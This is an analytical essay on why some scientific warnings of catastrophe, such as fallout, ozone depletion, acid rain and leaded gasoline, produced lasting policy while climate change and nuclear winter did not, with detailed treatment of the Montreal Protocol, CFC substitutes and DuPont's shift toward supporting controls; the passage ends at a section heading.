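# Why some scientific warnings of catastrophe led to lasting policy and others did not

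## Which warnings are compared, and what counts as lasting policy?

Since the 1950s, scientists have repeatedly warned governments that some ordinary industrial or military activity could do harm on a very large scale. Nuclear tests spread radioactive debris around the world. Gases from spray cans and refrigerators thinned the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Sulphur from coal-burning power plants acidified lakes, and lead added to gasoline built up in children's blood. In those four cases, governments adopted binding rules that have lasted for decades. Two other warnings, about climate change and the climatic effects of nuclear war, led to weak rules, rules that later governments abandoned, or no rules. People who debate how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these episodes as precedents but disagree about which one fits.

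### Three tests for a lasting policy

A finding is a scientific result, observed or modelled, that an activity threatens very large harm. Modelled results have to count because nobody can observe the aftermath of a nuclear war in advance. Durable policy is a binding rule that survives changes of government and measurably reduces the hazard at its source. Each part of that definition excludes something people often call a success.

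A binding rule places a legal obligation on those it covers. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, qualifies because it sets legally binding controls on both the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, a guide from the US atmospheric agency NOAA. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would outlaw nuclear tests everywhere, including underground, does not qualify. It has never taken effect because the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states refuse to ratify it, or give their final consent. Most of them stopped testing anyway, but a government can end this voluntary restraint with an announcement. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that the United States and Russia both threatened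 in late 2025 to resume testing.

A rule passes the test of survival only if it has stayed in force under a government that wanted to be rid of it. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change fails this test in the United States, which joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time after the presidency changed hands or shortly before it did. Rules can also expire, as New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, did in February 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute, records no successor. A treaty with an end date lasts beyond it only if governments agree to extend or replace it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere has no end date, and it outlived the Soviet Union, one of the three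 countries that first signed it.

The reduction has to appear at the source of the hazard because the damage can lag by decades. Production of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by treaty fell 98%, from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to some 45,000 tonnes by the end of 2010, according to UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme. But the chemicals already in the air break down slowly. NASA reported that their levels above Antarctica had fallen only about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to where they were before the ozone hole. UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* gives about 2066 as the expected date of recovery there, assuming that countries keep complying. The weather also affects the size of the hole. An unusually strong ring of polar winds made this year's hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). A NASA scientist estimated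 that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Judging the treaty by the size of the hole in 2026 would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that it had failed.

### The six warnings

Nuclear explosions above ground throw radioactive particles high into the atmosphere, and this fallout comes down over the whole planet. The UN's scientific committee on radiation published its first report on the danger in 1958. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits that report with laying the scientific grounds for a ban, though UNEP hosts the committee's secretariat and so is not a neutral judge. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*. The treaty still allowed underground tests.

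*Ozone loss.* In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals then common in sprays, refrigeration, foams and solvents, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, and every country has since joined it.

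*Acid rain.* In 1968 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén traced acid rain in Scandinavia to sulphur from factories and power plants elsewhere in Europe. Many European countries and Canada agreed in 1985 to binding cuts. The US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990.

*Leaded gasoline.* Refiners added lead to gasoline to make engines run smoothly. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, and later studies linked lead exposure to lower intelligence in children. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to begin reducing lead, and a full ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

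*Climate change.* A US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 and added binding emissions targets for rich countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Under the later Paris Agreement, each country sets its own targets.

In 1983, five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, published model results on nuclear winter, in which soot from cities burning in a nuclear war blocks sunlight and cools the continents. The cooling is predicted to make crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war. No government has adopted a binding rule in response.

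| Case | Finding | First binding rule | Years between | In force in late 2026? | Measured change in the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | 1958 | 1963 | 5 | Yes | Yearly dose per person from tritium in fallout: 7.2 microsieverts in 1962, 0.01 in 1999 |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1987 | 13 | Yes | Production of controlled chemicals down 98% from 1987 to 2010 |
| Acid rain | 1968 | 1985 (Europe and Canada), 1990 (US) | 17 and 22 | Yes | Sulphur dioxide from US power plants down about 95% since 1990 |
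| Leaded gasoline | 1965 | 1973 (US) | 8 | Yes, now a ban | Average lead in young US children's blood: about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s, under 1 today |
| Climate change | 1979 | 1997 | 18 | No global limit: Kyoto's last targets ended in 2020. Some laws bind, notably the European Union's | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up about 75% from 1990 to 2024 |
| Nuclear winter | 1983 | None | 43 so far | No rule | Warheads: about 70,300 in 1986, 12,187 in January 2026, for other reasons |

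The column of years gives the time from the first prominent finding to the year in which governments adopted a rule, and both dates are debatable. Geneticists were already warning about fallout in the mid-1950s, and counting from then would nearly double the five years listed for fallout. Counting from the discovery of the ozone hole instead of the 1974 hypothesis would reduce the ozone figure from thirteen years to two. Under any reasonable dating, though, slowness does not distinguish the failures from the successes, since the United States took longer to cap sulphur than the world took to agree on Kyoto.

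The measured changes also need careful interpretation. The fallout figure comes from Japan's Ministry of the Environment and covers only tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium loses half its radioactivity about every twelve years, so decay alone would have cut the 1962 dose roughly eightfold by 1999, and mixing into the oceans accounted for most of the remaining drop. The treaty stopped its members from adding more. France and China never signed, and they kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. For all fallout together, the yearly radiation dose fell from about 130 microsieverts in 1963 to about 10 in recent years. A dental X-ray gives several microsieverts.

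The 83% fall in warheads is the most misleading figure in the table because it can't be credited to the finding about nuclear winter. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by the Federation of American Scientists, place the overwhelming majority of the reduction in the 1990s and object when officials credit current or recent agreements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control treaties with allowing the American and Russian cuts. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since important treaties date from the end of the Cold War, when the rivalry behind the arsenals was collapsing. Neither treats nuclear winter as the cause, and no arms treaty bases its limits on how much smoke a war would produce. SIPRI expects the total number of warheads to start rising in the coming years,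 as the dismantling of old ones slows and the deployment of new ones speeds up.

### Why countries hold back

Several of these hazards share a difficulty that economists call free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without showing any yourself. Suppose ten households share one boiler and split the gas bill equally. Each could cut the building's bill by $100 by turning its heating down, but would pay $30 to avoid the discomfort. A household that turns its heating down alone saves only $10, its tenth of the $100, so it ends up $20 worse off. If all ten do it, each saves $100 and ends up $70 better off. But any one of them could then turn its heating back up and still save $90 because of the other nine, with no discomfort. Each household does better by leaving the restraint to its neighbours, and if they all reason this way, nobody turns the heating down.

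Ozone and climate both encourage free riding, because each country pays for its own emission cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. Leaded gasoline barely raises this problem, since a country that bans it keeps most of the benefit through lower lead levels in its own children's blood. Acid rain lies in between. Winds carry sulphur across some borders, and the countries upwind have the least reason to act. The problem is worse for nuclear weapons, because a state that disarms alone not only provides a benefit that others share but may also leave itself weaker than an enemy. These differences matter because a remedy for free riding cannot explain success where there was little free riding.

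### Five explanations and how they could fail

Each of the usual explanations for the difference in outcomes can be put as a prediction.

1. If cheap substitutes decide the matter, governments should adopt lasting rules only where another product or practice already delivers most of the benefit of the hazardous one at a similar cost. A lasting rule that came before its substitute would count against this. So would a substitute that became cheap while policy stayed weak.
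2. If industry interests decide it, lasting rules should appear only where the main producers expect to gain from controls, or at least to lose little. The order of events is critical here. Producers who changed sides once regulation looked certain were adapting to policy that already had other causes.
3. If visible harm is what moves governments, rules should follow injuries that people can see or measure, such as a lake without fish or radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Action on theory alone is evidence against it, and there was some: the United States and a few other countries restricted CFC sprays in the 1970s, before anyone had seen an ozone hole.
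4. If party politics is the main cause, rules that both major parties supported should last, and rules that one party passed alone should fall when it loses power. This prediction is the easiest to make circular. Parties may agree about a rule because it is cheap or because industry has accepted it, in which case their agreement explains little by itself.
5. If treaty design matters most, the agreements that last should be self-enforcing, meaning that their own rewards and penalties make joining and complying each member's best choice. The 1963 test ban is awkward for this view from the start. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, its negotiators could not agree on a mechanism for verification and left each side to rely on its own monitoring, yet the treaty is still in effect.

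### What six cases can and cannot settle

Treating each of the five explanations as simply present or absent gives 32 possible combinations, but there are only six cases. The ozone case has nearly everything: substitutes on the way, a major producer (DuPont) in favour of controls, a dramatic hole, a Republican president who backed the treaty, and rules that penalised countries outside it. Its success is therefore compatible with all five explanations and does not show which is right. A small set of cases is more useful for refuting strong claims. A single lasting rule made without a cheap substitute would disprove the claim that lasting policy *requires* one. Testing the weaker claim, that a cheap substitute makes lasting policy more likely, would take far more cases than have occurred.

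The selection of cases is also biased toward famous ones. Writers often discuss the Montreal Protocol because it worked, but studying only successes cannot show whether failures shared the same features. Including climate change and nuclear winter reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the list still omits warnings that governments ignored and everyone then forgot, as well as warnings that turned out to be false alarms.

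The six warnings are also not independent of one another. Diplomats modelled the climate treaties on the ozone treaties, with a general framework first and binding targets later. American regulators let refiners trade lead allowances in the 1980s, and Congress then used trading on a much larger scale for sulphur. The chemist Paul Crutzen, whose work on smoke from nuclear war prompted the 1983 study, had earlier made his name on the chemistry of ozone. A later success may therefore owe something to an earlier one, and a later failure may reflect opposition from companies that had learned from earlier fights what regulation could do.

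The most useful comparisons are often within a single case, where much of the background stays the same. In 1963 three governments banned nuclear tests in the air but kept the right to test underground. They had the same weapons and scientific advice in both decisions, so some difference between the two kinds of test must explain the different outcomes. This leaves far fewer possible explanations than comparing fallout with gasoline does.

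## Did ozone policy succeed because replacing CFCs was cheap?

Some governments restricted CFCs in spray cans about a decade before any of those governments restricted the chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. A pump or a roll-on stick could replace a CFC spray at almost no cost, whereas many of the other uses needed new chemicals. If ozone policy succeeded because substitutes were cheap, binding rules on the uses that needed new chemicals should have come only after industry had affordable replacements.

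### From spray cans to a full phase-out

American consumers reacted to the 1974 hypothesis before their government did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008), a legal scholar's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, reports that consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Sprays were then the largest use of CFCs, and the United States accounted for nearly half of world consumption. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs as a propellant in non-essential sprays, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries adopted their own bans. Germany wanted a ban across the European Community but got only a partial cut in sprays and a freeze on production capacity.

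In October 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed going further by freezing American CFC production at its current level and letting companies trade permits to use CFCs (Rabin, 1981, *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*). The EPA did not propose deep cuts because it doubted that the United States could achieve much alone. It calculated that if other countries did nothing, an immediate 70% cut in American emissions would lower the eventual loss of ozone only from 32% to 26%. Industry blocked even the freeze, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, opposed new regulation in general. By 1986 world production had climbed back to the level of the mid-1970s.

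International negotiations then moved quickly. American officials proposed a 95% cut in CFCs and the Europeans a freeze. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise, requiring a 50% cut by 1998 and, from 1992, a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Governments tightened the treaty in London in 1990, agreeing to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1 January 1996.

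### Were the substitutes ready?

Many accounts hold that CFCs were cheap to replace. The New York Times wrote in 2002 that replacements had been "readily available", and Sunstein writes that American industry began to shift its position in 1986, apparently because of significant progress on safe substitutes.

A few years earlier, few people in government would have thought CFCs were cheap to replace. Once aerosol sprays had been dealt with, EPA asked the National Academy of Sciences and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how much further the United States could cut its use of CFCs. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that RAND put the largest feasible reduction at 25% and the Academy at 50%, whatever the price. RAND also expected American emissions to more than double by 1990. It found no technical standard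 that would help with car air conditioners or building insulation, two of the most important uses. In *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) reviewed about 100 methods for RAND and judged that nine could work without serious economic effects.

These studies relied on surveys and interviews with the companies that stood to lose from regulation, so their low estimates of how far CFC use could be cut are poor evidence of what chemists could have achieved. They are better evidence of what governments had reason to believe, since supporters of deep cuts lacked the technical knowledge to prove the companies wrong.

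Cost estimates were discouraging too. Manufacturers began research on substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1981, having concluded that the new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). Two economists estimated in 1983 that capping production at 1980 levels would raise the price of CFCs themselves by 500 to 1,000%. This higher figure reflects scarcity under a cap, which can push the price of CFCs far above the cost of making a replacement.

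The best evidence that substitutes existed comes from a September 1986 position statement by DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs. DuPont said that by 1980 its research programme had identified several environmentally acceptable compounds with the right physical properties for some uses, though not all. One was already in large-scale production. The company wrote that no one had a market or regulatory incentive to commercialise the rest. With such an incentive, it expected to be selling alternatives in volume in roughly five years.

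CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and the chlorine destroys ozone. The refrigerant CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does none. HFC-32 is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which turned out to be a problem for the climate. Chemists had known about such molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, find affordable ways to make them in bulk and redesign equipment around them.

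That work had barely begun when governments signed the treaty in 1987. The most important substitutes were known molecules but not yet products. Half a year later, in March 1988, DuPont and its competitor Allied-Signal still expected at least five years of safety tests before they could sell their replacements for the main refrigerants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

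### What happened to research after 1987

A company might have finished developing CFC substitutes and kept them secret until regulation made them profitable. Dugoua tested this possibility and the broader question of whether the treaty caused the research that followed it.

The study tracks 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua searched the text of about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules. The yearly counts were low and nearly flat until 1987, then climbed steeply.

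Research on industrial chemicals might have grown in those years even without the treaty, so Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone policy. The comparison group was the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987. The estimated effect of the treaty is the change in the count for CFC substitutes after 1987 minus the change for the comparison chemicals over the same years. Anything that raised research on both groups equally, such as a growing economy, cancels out.

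By this method, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year from 1988 to 1992, against an average of 5.4 before the treaty, an increase of almost 400%. Articles rose by more than 500%. These figures are probably too high as a measure of total activity because 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule and are counted several times. Dugoua therefore repeated the analysis, treating all 14 substitutes as one and comparing them with a mixture of pollutants weighted to match their earlier history. The increases fell but were still large, at about 135% for patents and 177% for articles.

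If companies had been hiding finished technology, we would expect them to have rushed to patent it once the treaty was signed, before a competitor did. Dugoua's monthly counts show no such burst. Patenting rose gradually, and 87% of the firms that patented in this field after 1987 had never done so before. One sign of a head start is that DuPont and Allied applied within weeks of the signing for patents that other inventors later cited heavily, but most of their patenting came from 1989 onwards.

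Public alarm may also have driven the rise in patents, since scientists firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs in March 1988. But patents also rose sharply for nearly all of the substitutes with purely industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, where shoppers had no influence. The harder problem is that the study can't separate the effect of the 1987 treaty from that of later rules, including the amendments of 1990 and 1992 and the national laws that put them into effect, so it measures their combined effect. It also counts patents, which indicate how much effort companies made but are a poor guide to how cheap the results were. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the research was finished before the rules arrived.

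### Why the cuts outran the rules

Engineers at companies that did not want to help regulators knew much of what regulators needed to know about replacing CFCs. The 1987 treaty changed this partly by accident. It provided for expert panels to review new findings, and in late 1988 the organisers of the technology panel, later called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, decided to recruit mainly from industry. Most members came from companies that used CFCs. The panel at first excluded CFC producers, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction, but it admitted them from 1990.

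The members worked in separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses, and assessed specific technologies for specific applications. The organisers chose people who understood the same technology but had different financial interests. A company selling one alternative could expose exaggerated claims about a rival product. Companies that would have to pay for a hasty switch restrained those that hoped to profit from it.

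Employers released their best engineers to the panel because they needed the answers. The 50% cut seriously threatened CFC users in the United States, who had already given up sprays and had no easy reductions of that size left. The panel let companies pool expertise with competitors, protected from antitrust law, and its members learned early which new products would sell. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the panel repeatedly told governments they could cut further and faster than they had thought, and these judgments usually proved accurate or somewhat cautious. Members then took the methods back to their industries. Companies cut CFC use faster than the treaty required, and governments tightened the treaty to match.

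The panel did less well on topics where companies believed they could still block further controls. Companies sent few serious experts to work on those topics, and the reports were technically weak. Because the panel's procedures were much the same throughout, this suggests that companies' expectations affected the quality of its work. Good information about cheap reductions emerged where companies already expected to have to make them.

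Companies made some of the quickest reductions without new chemistry, by recovering and recycling CFCs or by no longer wasting them. They could have done this before the treaty, but CFCs were so cheap that few users had bothered.

As late as January 1990, DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such warnings. Less than three years later, governments chose a deadline six months earlier than the one DuPont had warned against.

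### Cheap compared with what?

A replacement that costs five times as much as the original can still be worth buying if it prevents enough harm. Sunstein uses this reasoning to explain why the ozone and climate treaties fared differently in the United States, based on estimates available when the government was making its decisions.

| Treaty | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US if all parties comply | Benefit to the US of acting alone |
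|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (1985 dollars) | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Kyoto (1990 dollars) | $325 billion | $12 billion | About zero |

On these figures, the United States had little temptation to free ride on ozone because, unlike the households with the shared boiler, it stood to gain from limiting CFCs even if no other country did. On the Kyoto figures, it would not have gained from cutting greenhouse gas emissions on its own.

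The estimates of Montreal's benefits come from EPA and consist mostly of avoided disease. The agency projected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 with a 50% cut in CFCs. To express lives saved over 178 years as a single sum, analysts must put a price on each life and choose a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they shrink future benefits to compare them with present costs. EPA chose a low rate, which gives distant benefits more weight. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at 2%, but only about $3,000 at 6%.

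The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it set no limits for developing countries and required only modest cuts from rich ones. They also expected 2.5°C of warming to cost the United States 0.45% of its income, compared with 4.93% for India. If companies could have bought emission permits anywhere in the world, the treaty's cost to the United States would have fallen from $325 billion to $91 billion.

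The Montreal and Kyoto protocols differed much more in their expected benefits than in their costs. Kyoto would have cost the United States about 15 times as much as Montreal, but Montreal's expected benefits were about 300 times as large. If Montreal had cost as much as Kyoto, its estimated benefits would still have been about eleven times its costs. Even with worldwide permit trading, Kyoto would have cost more than seven times its expected benefits. The low cost of replacing CFCs therefore explains less of the contrast than the size of the harm and the treaty's ability to prevent it.

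Sunstein presents the numbers as what decision-makers perceived, and concedes that a lower discount rate could greatly increase the benefits of climate action. By 2012 he was arguing that a sensible climate agreement would have benefits far greater than its costs, as Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) noted.

Two replies appeared alongside the 2008 article. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, rejects the Kyoto figures altogether. He argues that nobody could estimate the chance of a catastrophe such as a halt to the Gulf Stream, and that many of the losses, from damaged ecosystems to vanished cultures, have no meaningful price. He also objects to judging Kyoto by its first targets, because negotiators intended it as the first of several steps. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich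 countries showed that they would cut their own emissions. This objection is strong, because an assessment of the Montreal Protocol that stopped at its original 50% cut would also have missed most of what it achieved.

Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a US official from 1992 to 2001, doubts that any such calculation drove American policy on Kyoto. Government departments had different mandates and valued different things, Congress was hostile to regulation, and the Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry. President Bush reportedly answered "It wouldn't be cool" when a staff member asked him in 2001 why he would not sign the treaty.

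Sunstein's account has more support in the case of the ozone treaty. Within the Reagan administration, the EPA and the sceptical budget office disagreed about controls until the president's economic advisers found that they would cost less and achieve more than expected. But the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, remembered a less orderly process, in which Reagan unexpectedly overruled members of his administration. Others have suggested that Reagan was influenced by his operations for skin cancer. The economic analysis made approval easier to defend, but it may not have decided the matter.

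The other reply came from the director of the Congressional Budget Office and his senior adviser on climate. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that perceived costs and benefits matter but find a flaw in Sunstein's proposal to give China generous emission permits so that it would join a climate treaty. China could sell its spare permits, some of them to American companies, which would make the treaty a worse deal for the United States on Sunstein's own figures. They also explain that those figures look so small because the underlying model treats a small chance of an enormous loss as a modest but certain one. Orszag and Dinan would treat emission cuts more like insurance, which people buy even when they expect to pay more in premiums than they will claim.

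### What "cheap" meant before and after the treaty

In an influential 1994 model of environmental treaties, the economist Scott Barrett showed that many countries will join and comply only when cutting pollution is so cheap that they would have done most of it anyway. For years the Montreal Protocol served as the standard example. Dugoua keeps the model's logic but lets the cost of further cuts fall as companies gain experience with the first ones. Suppose governments will pay up to $5 a kilogram to eliminate CFCs. Eliminating the first half costs $2 a kilogram and the second half $10, so they agree to eliminate only the first half. If the research this sets off lowers the cost of the second half to $4, they will agree to eliminate that too at their next meeting, even though they care no more about ozone than before.

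Part of the change in the relative prices of CFCs and their substitutes between 1987 and 1992 came from policy. The United States taxed CFCs from 1990, and by the mid-1990s the tax had reached $4.35 a pound, nearly half the legal price, according to Chemical and Engineering News' *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*. A black market had developed by then. Chemical Week's *CFC prices rise above dropping HFC prices, spread should widen* quoted an executive of the British chemical company ICI as saying that the new refrigerant HFC-134a had gained a price advantage over CFC-12 in the United States. Many customers still delayed switching because converting their equipment was expensive. Because the tax raised the price of CFCs, prices from those years alone don't show that the substitute would have been cheaper without it.

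Some alternatives did save money. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that one group of fluorocarbon-free replacements would cost $200 a tonne less than CFCs. The new equipment would add $2,000 a tonne, which users would recover in about ten years.

There is no agreed figure for the total cost. Sunstein writes that innovation kept it below EPA's estimate of $21 billion. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, forecast $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American cooling equipment alone. *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, written by a DuPont author near the end of the phase-out, also described the costs as high. The estimates cover different rules and periods, so they are hard to compare, but even the highest is under 3% of the benefit EPA projected.

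Before 1987, replacing CFCs was cheap only for spray cans and a few other uses. For refrigeration and air conditioning, calling replacement "cheap" meant expecting that companies could meet a 50% cut within about a decade if they invested in research. Governments made that cut binding before the main replacements were on sale, so lasting policy does not require a ready substitute. But governments did have a short list of promising molecules and a large producer's estimate that development would take about five years, and they waited until the research had advanced before agreeing to a complete phase-out.

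## When does an industry support controls on its own product?

In 1980 DuPont helped organise a lobby against further American controls on CFCs. In September 1986 it asked governments to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It had made no breakthrough on substitutes in between, and its list of promising ones dated from 1980. To explain the reversal, we need to know what else had changed for DuPont and why one company's position mattered so much.

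### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, and that small groups manage better than large ones. Suppose a proposed rule would cost the makers of a chemical $100 million and save the public $300 million in medical bills, and that a lobbying campaign costs $5 million. If two companies of equal size make the chemical, each stands to lose $50 million and would pay for the campaign alone if necessary. If the public consists of 30 million people, each stands to gain $10. Hardly anyone will give up a day's work for that, especially since one more letter to Congress is unlikely to change the result. This is the same free riding as with the households and their boiler, except that people now leave the political work to one another.

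Large groups can organise if they can reward members who contribute or penalise those who don't. Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, gives the example of American farm organisations, which collect most of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives and insurance companies. Consumers have no such device, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for them.

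The sociologist Pamela Oliver thinks the evidence contradicts Olson's claim about group size, since larger groups also have more resources and more potential contributors. The collapse in demand for spray cans in the 1970s supports her view, because millions of Americans gave up a product even though no single purchase could affect the ozone layer. But giving it up required almost no sacrifice, and public attention faded once CFC sprays were gone, while the companies still had a product to defend.

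Olson's argument helps predict who will organise but not what they will ask for, because a handful of producers can agree either to block a rule or to support it. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, distinguish two situations. In the one they call Olsonian, a rule's costs fall on a few firms while its benefits spread thinly across the public, so the firms fight the rule and it is unstable. In the other, which they call Stiglerian after the economist George Stigler, the regulated firms profit from the rule while its costs spread thinly across everyone else. Those firms lobby for the rule, and it tends to last. On this account, CFC producers' support would depend on whether they could expect to profit from whatever replaced CFCs.

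### How DuPont came to want a treaty

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives the fullest account of DuPont's decision and draws on information from company officials. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Then, before any federal ban, Johnson Wax and other makers of consumer products began to abandon CFC sprays, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American producers could now make more CFCs than they could sell, and for more than a decade prices at best kept up with inflation. European companies kept supplying CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because the United States had acted alone.

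After that experience, DuPont had good reason to fear another rule that applied only in the United States. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and users. Once the Reagan administration had removed the threat of a new rule, DuPont dropped its research on substitutes, which had cost about $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

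By 1986 the threat had returned. CFC use was growing again, the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. The EPA could also legally act without proof of harm, because a 1977 law required only a reasonable expectation of danger, as Benedick (2005) recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*.

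In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and the director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. An international limit would at least bind European producers too. In September the Alliance announced that it would accept international controls, and DuPont followed with its own statement.

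DuPont also stood to make money. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Making them would take advanced chemical engineering and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few rivals could compete. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs remained on sale, which meant only governments could create the market. Customers were also unlikely to resist very hard. If a refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a replacement at ten times the price adds $18 to an appliance that costs several hundred.

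DuPont would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, but it backed the 50% cut agreed in Montreal because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out under American law. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, then upset part of its commercial plan. They switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a substitute. Falkner concludes that the treaty was a second-best outcome for producers, who had fought regulation for over ten years and paid heavily to convert.

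DuPont's behavior in the early 1980s is the best evidence of how much the hope of profit mattered by itself. The company already knew about the substitutes and that they would cost more than CFCs, but it did not ask for regulation to create a market for them. It asked for regulation only after it expected to be regulated anyway.

### Did DuPont follow the science?

The company gave a simpler explanation. Glas, the head of its CFC division, says in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position evolved with the best available scientific information. In 1975 DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and in less than a week DuPont's senior managers decided to end production entirely. One executive told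 Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

This explanation works better for 1988 than for 1986. In its 1986 statement, DuPont wrote that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that an adequate understanding was still many years away. The company had treated similar uncertainty in the 1970s as a reason to wait, but now treated it as a reason to limit emissions. DuPont justified the change by pointing to the renewed growth in CFC use, which did make waiting more dangerous. But European producers also knew about the growth, and it did not persuade them. By 1988, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years, so the panel's findings brought forward a change the company already expected to make.

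The political scientist Peter Haas gives the credit to scientists outside the company. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews to argue that an international network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials supplied the evidence and pressed for controls. In his account, the network influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation that other governments and companies faced. McFarland's role fits this account, since he advised DuPont's managers and was the only industry member of the 1988 panel. But Haas counts Benedick, the chief American negotiator, as part of the network, which makes it hard to distinguish the network's influence from ordinary pressure by the American government.

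Falkner objects that the panel's report did not dictate any particular policy. Most companies that used CFCs read the same findings and kept defending the 50% cut as a reasonable compromise. He also calls the report inconclusive, which is difficult to reconcile with Benedick's description of it as hard evidence that CFCs were to blame, but his objection doesn't depend on that point. If the evidence alone had decided the matter, companies with the same evidence should have acted at the same time. DuPont acted that week because of the panel's findings, and before its customers did because of its commercial position.

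### Why European producers held out longer

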